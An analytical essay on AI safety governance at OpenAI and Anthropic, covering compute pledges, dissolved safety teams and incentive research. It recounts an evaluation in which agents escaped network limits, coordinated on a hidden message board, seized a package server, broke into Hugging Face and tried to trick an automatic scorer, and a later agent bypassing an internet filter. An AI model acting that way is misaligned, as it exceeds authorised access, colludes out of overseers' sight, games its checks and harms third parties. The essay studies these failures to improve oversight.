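Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its total every year, it would have 800 units by 2026, and the promised 20 would be only 2.5 percent. The wording was also unclear about how much the team should have in any one year, so a researcher who couldn't get chips would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise. A promised share of each month's total would be much easier to check, especially if the company published what each team used.

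### Dissolving a safety team

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his complaint in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI had dissolved the team by then, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

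In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that other groups took over the team's duties but doesn't give the company's reasons.

There is a reasonable case for such changes. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may see faults earlier, and product engineers can't treat safety as another department's job. But a researcher who joins a product group also reports to a manager who has to meet a launch date. If a company puts two safety researchers in each of ten product groups, every manager can move them to launch work for the month before a launch, and safety work stops without any senior executive deciding to stop it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports keeping hard-to-measure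 work separate for this reason.

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. If they stay for six months, that amounts to 75 engineer-years. Much of this work would protect customers' data or keep the service running, which Anthropic has commercial reasons to do anyway, and it may not help a researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves. It also matters who decides when the engineers go back. If a product manager can recall them before the next launch, that manager still controls their time.

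### Safety research that helps the product

Commercial interests can also influence which safety problems a company studies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It then considers whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful.

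The largest group of papers, 39 percent, was about improving how models learn from human feedback. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful, so a company that didn't care about safety would still pay for it. Robustness accounted for 13 percent. Two papers were about systems that are safe by design, and only one was about building "model organisms", simple demonstrations of a fault such as deception that researchers can use to test remedies. None dealt specifically with risks from interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to gain much more incentive to study any of these last three subjects.

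The lack of papers on interactions looks worse in hindsight, because hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in. Still, paper counts are a crude measure of effort, because companies keep some safety research secret and one paper may take one person a month or a large team a year. Delaney and colleagues also left out the convictions of staff and leaders, who may support research that brings no commercial return. A company that wants such research should probably reserve resources for it, because a team studying model organisms will rarely get chips when competing with a team that promises a better product.

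### What a fixed share would cost

Gan models a company that starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and within 18 months its models progress from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A regulator can shift computing power into safety research, but must limit how much service customers lose and how long each advance is delayed.

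In Gan's baseline, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. If the company doubled the safety share to 10 percent by taking 5 percentage points from capability research, that research would therefore slow by only about 5 percent at any given date and level of capability.

It may be better to take the computing power from customers instead. In the model, this depends on how much customers gain once the research is finished. If all the freed chips can serve them immediately, they lose a lot from a delay and are better off giving up some service now. But Gan also cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing went to things other than paying customers. With a split like that, it is better in the model to take the extra safety share from capability research.

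In the main scenario, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Extra safety research, concentrated early, reduces this to 51 percent, but customers lose about two months of average service. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan assumed both the starting risk and how safety research reduces it, so these figures aren't forecasts.

Gan's most relevant finding for a pledge like OpenAI's is that committing a constant share to safety research had little downside in the cases tested, even when nobody yet knew how productive that research would be. The exception is safety research that also speeds up capability research, as work on human feedback can. Gan notes that safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, so a manager could meet a 10 percent quota by relabelling product research. Someone outside the product groups would need to inspect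 a sample of the projects counted towards the quota.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a routine evaluation. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet, but they could install software from an internal package server. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, describes what staff noticed and how they responded:

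| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued through June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
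| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the server and closed the known holes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July |

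The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI learned of its own role about a week later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders who investigated the network scan in June also knew about it. But when OpenAI repaired the server in early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. Staff removed a shared password and blocked the flaws that the agents had used. Within two days of the rebuild, the agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw, and they soon had a new message board.

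### Why the test continued

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand from the position of the person on call. An agent that scans a network during a hacking test is doing roughly what it was assigned to do, but in the wrong place. Stopping the run is certain to cause a visible loss, because colleagues won't get the results they are waiting for. If the person on call is 95 percent sure that the activity is harmless, she will probably look foolish for stopping it. OpenAI doesn't discuss anyone's pay or targets, but these pressures can exist without a bonus.

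A week later, the agents' activity made the package server unavailable, and staff took it offline the same day they investigated. By then they had stronger evidence, since they could see that agents had administrator control. But a broken server also interrupts other people's work, so somebody has to deal with it immediately, whereas an agent that quietly exceeds its permissions inconveniences nobody until it does harm.

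Finding and removing impossible tasks from ExploitGym could have removed much of the agents' reason to look for a way out. Its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and in OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An engineer who had spent two weeks on this work would have had a shorter test to show for it, and nobody would have known what she had prevented. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap begins when teams put off maintenance like this.

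OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. An agent that got round a restriction and completed its task could receive the same positive score as one that had done the task properly. The company discovered this by reviewing the models' written reasoning after the incident. It already monitored such reasoning, but mainly when staff used its models for coding, and much less in research experiments.

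### What changed, and who has checked

Since the incident, OpenAI has restricted network access from its research systems and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Colleagues who want to continue a test must show that it is safe, so someone on call no longer has to justify stopping it.

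This rule alone might not have stopped the test in June. The responders had traced the scan to a hacking evaluation, so they might have called the alert a false alarm. OpenAI is also writing a list of events that staff must always escalate, including attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The list should help more, since both had happened by June and staff wouldn't have to guess whether harm would follow before escalating them. The company says it will also specify who may order a pause and who may approve a restart.

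Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. In a blog post about the same work, Greenblatt (2026) lists what they didn't examine, including OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

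| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| An intruder broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew of its own role |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood, from OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' messages |
| Staff saw warning signs in May and June | OpenAI |
| The new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | OpenAI |
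| The new restrictions will contain future agents | OpenAI |

OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, which makes the technical account more credible. But that validation doesn't show whether staff would now act on an alert, and the June alert shows that they may not respond to a warning.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but the outside investigators at METR concluded that most of the effort went into learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the right answers, but their reasoning showed that they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. If METR is right, hiding the answers better wouldn't remove the main reason for the attack.

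### Pauses and a withheld release

By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the internal model behind most of the attack, and larger pauses followed. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

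In September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

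These decisions must have been expensive, and they are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes delay a product for safety. They are weaker evidence about the authority of employees below them, such as whether an engineer who finds a fault during routine work can hold a release herself or must persuade an executive to do it.

Customers can see that a model hasn't been released, but they have to trust the company about whether a training run has stopped. Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules about large training runs and that cloud providers can tell training from customer use. A developer could therefore let an outside party confirm a pause in training without showing that party the model.

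In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that one careful company can't make the industry safer by falling behind. But the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the company has the most to gain from breaking it. An engineer who thinks the safeguards are inadequate could previously cite the commitment, but now she may also have to argue that the company is far enough ahead to pause, which her executives can judge better than she can.

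Anthropic still paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. So a company can pause without having promised to, but the earlier commitment was useful because it let employees and outsiders tell in advance when a pause was due.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

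David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling OpenAI's culture broken. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its plan for managing severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *The Indian Express*.

OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports Robinson's objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Mint quotes him as also arguing that companies should draw on safety expertise from other fields. He wrote that before building much more capable systems, companies need new science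 to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. It also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch problems earlier in training.

The pauses support part of that reply, but most of them followed an incident, as Robinson's argument predicts. Trial and error works well when a company notices a failure quickly and can undo it. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT‑4o within days, but it couldn't undo the break-in at Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible for the break-in had never been released, so more caution about launches wouldn't have prevented it. Robinson's argument is therefore stronger if it covers internal testing as well as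 products.

Robinson's comparison with other industries is imperfect because, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, aviation and nuclear engineering learned many of their lessons from disasters. They now require several independent protections so that one error doesn't kill anyone. Robinson says AI companies have far less of this redundancy, and he cites a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Engineers with the authority to stop a test also need a shutdown mechanism that works, so a company should practise emergency shutdowns before it needs one.

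Robinson thought he should have stayed to push for change, but the company's pace made this nearly impossible. This is one insider's view, and someone who has just resigned has reason to defend that decision. But his complaint about haste is hard to dismiss, because he had seen a dozen launches in a job that required him to know what the safety tests had found.

### What embedded evaluators can do

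OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited outside evaluators to work inside the company. The usefulness of this work depends heavily on the terms, as METR's July investigation at OpenAI shows. METR took no fee, as is its policy for such assessments, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and extended this to six after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

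OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the companies it evaluates. METR says its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was aware it might discourage them from inviting investigators again. This concern influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though METR stands by its conclusions. Levitt and Snyder's argument for independent auditors is weaker if the company chooses whom to invite back.

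The companies also take a risk when they give outsiders access. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for publicly available models, after a researcher's home-made program left a server open to the internet for several days. The researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR also found that some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle, though it believes no attacker saw it. A developer can fairly require good security before it shares unreleased models, as long as it doesn't use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing test results.

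The longer arrangements that followed let evaluators see problems before a release, whereas the July investigators arrived after the damage was done. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have given evaluators the power to delay a release. An evaluator who finds a serious fault two days before a launch can warn the company and perhaps publish the concerns later, when the model may already have millions of users.

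A company could let its evaluators delay a release for 14 days and require the board to give written reasons for overruling them. The evaluators would need a fixed term, perhaps three years, and money from a fund that several developers pay into. Otherwise the company could replace an evaluator who used the power. Two weeks would give evaluators time to repeat a doubtful test without letting a mistaken objection ruin the company.

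### Routine or embarrassment

OpenAI staff fixed the package server on 5 and 6 July without any public pressure, so routine incident response worked up to a point. They cut off the agents' access to the server, shut down the model and rewrote the escalation rules only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Publicity probably sped up these later steps, but OpenAI also learned in those same days how serious the problem was, and a company that cared only about safety would have reacted to that too.

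OpenAI says many of its improved training methods were in development well before the incident. If so, the incident gave existing work a higher priority. That would fit the other evidence, since the company already knew how to monitor a model's reasoning but hadn't extended the monitoring to the experiments that most needed it.

Incidents that never become news would provide a better test. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. With such logs, someone could compare how long companies took to fix equally serious faults with and without publicity. If a typical repair took 10 days after a news story and 90 days without one, the companies' own incentives would be too weak.
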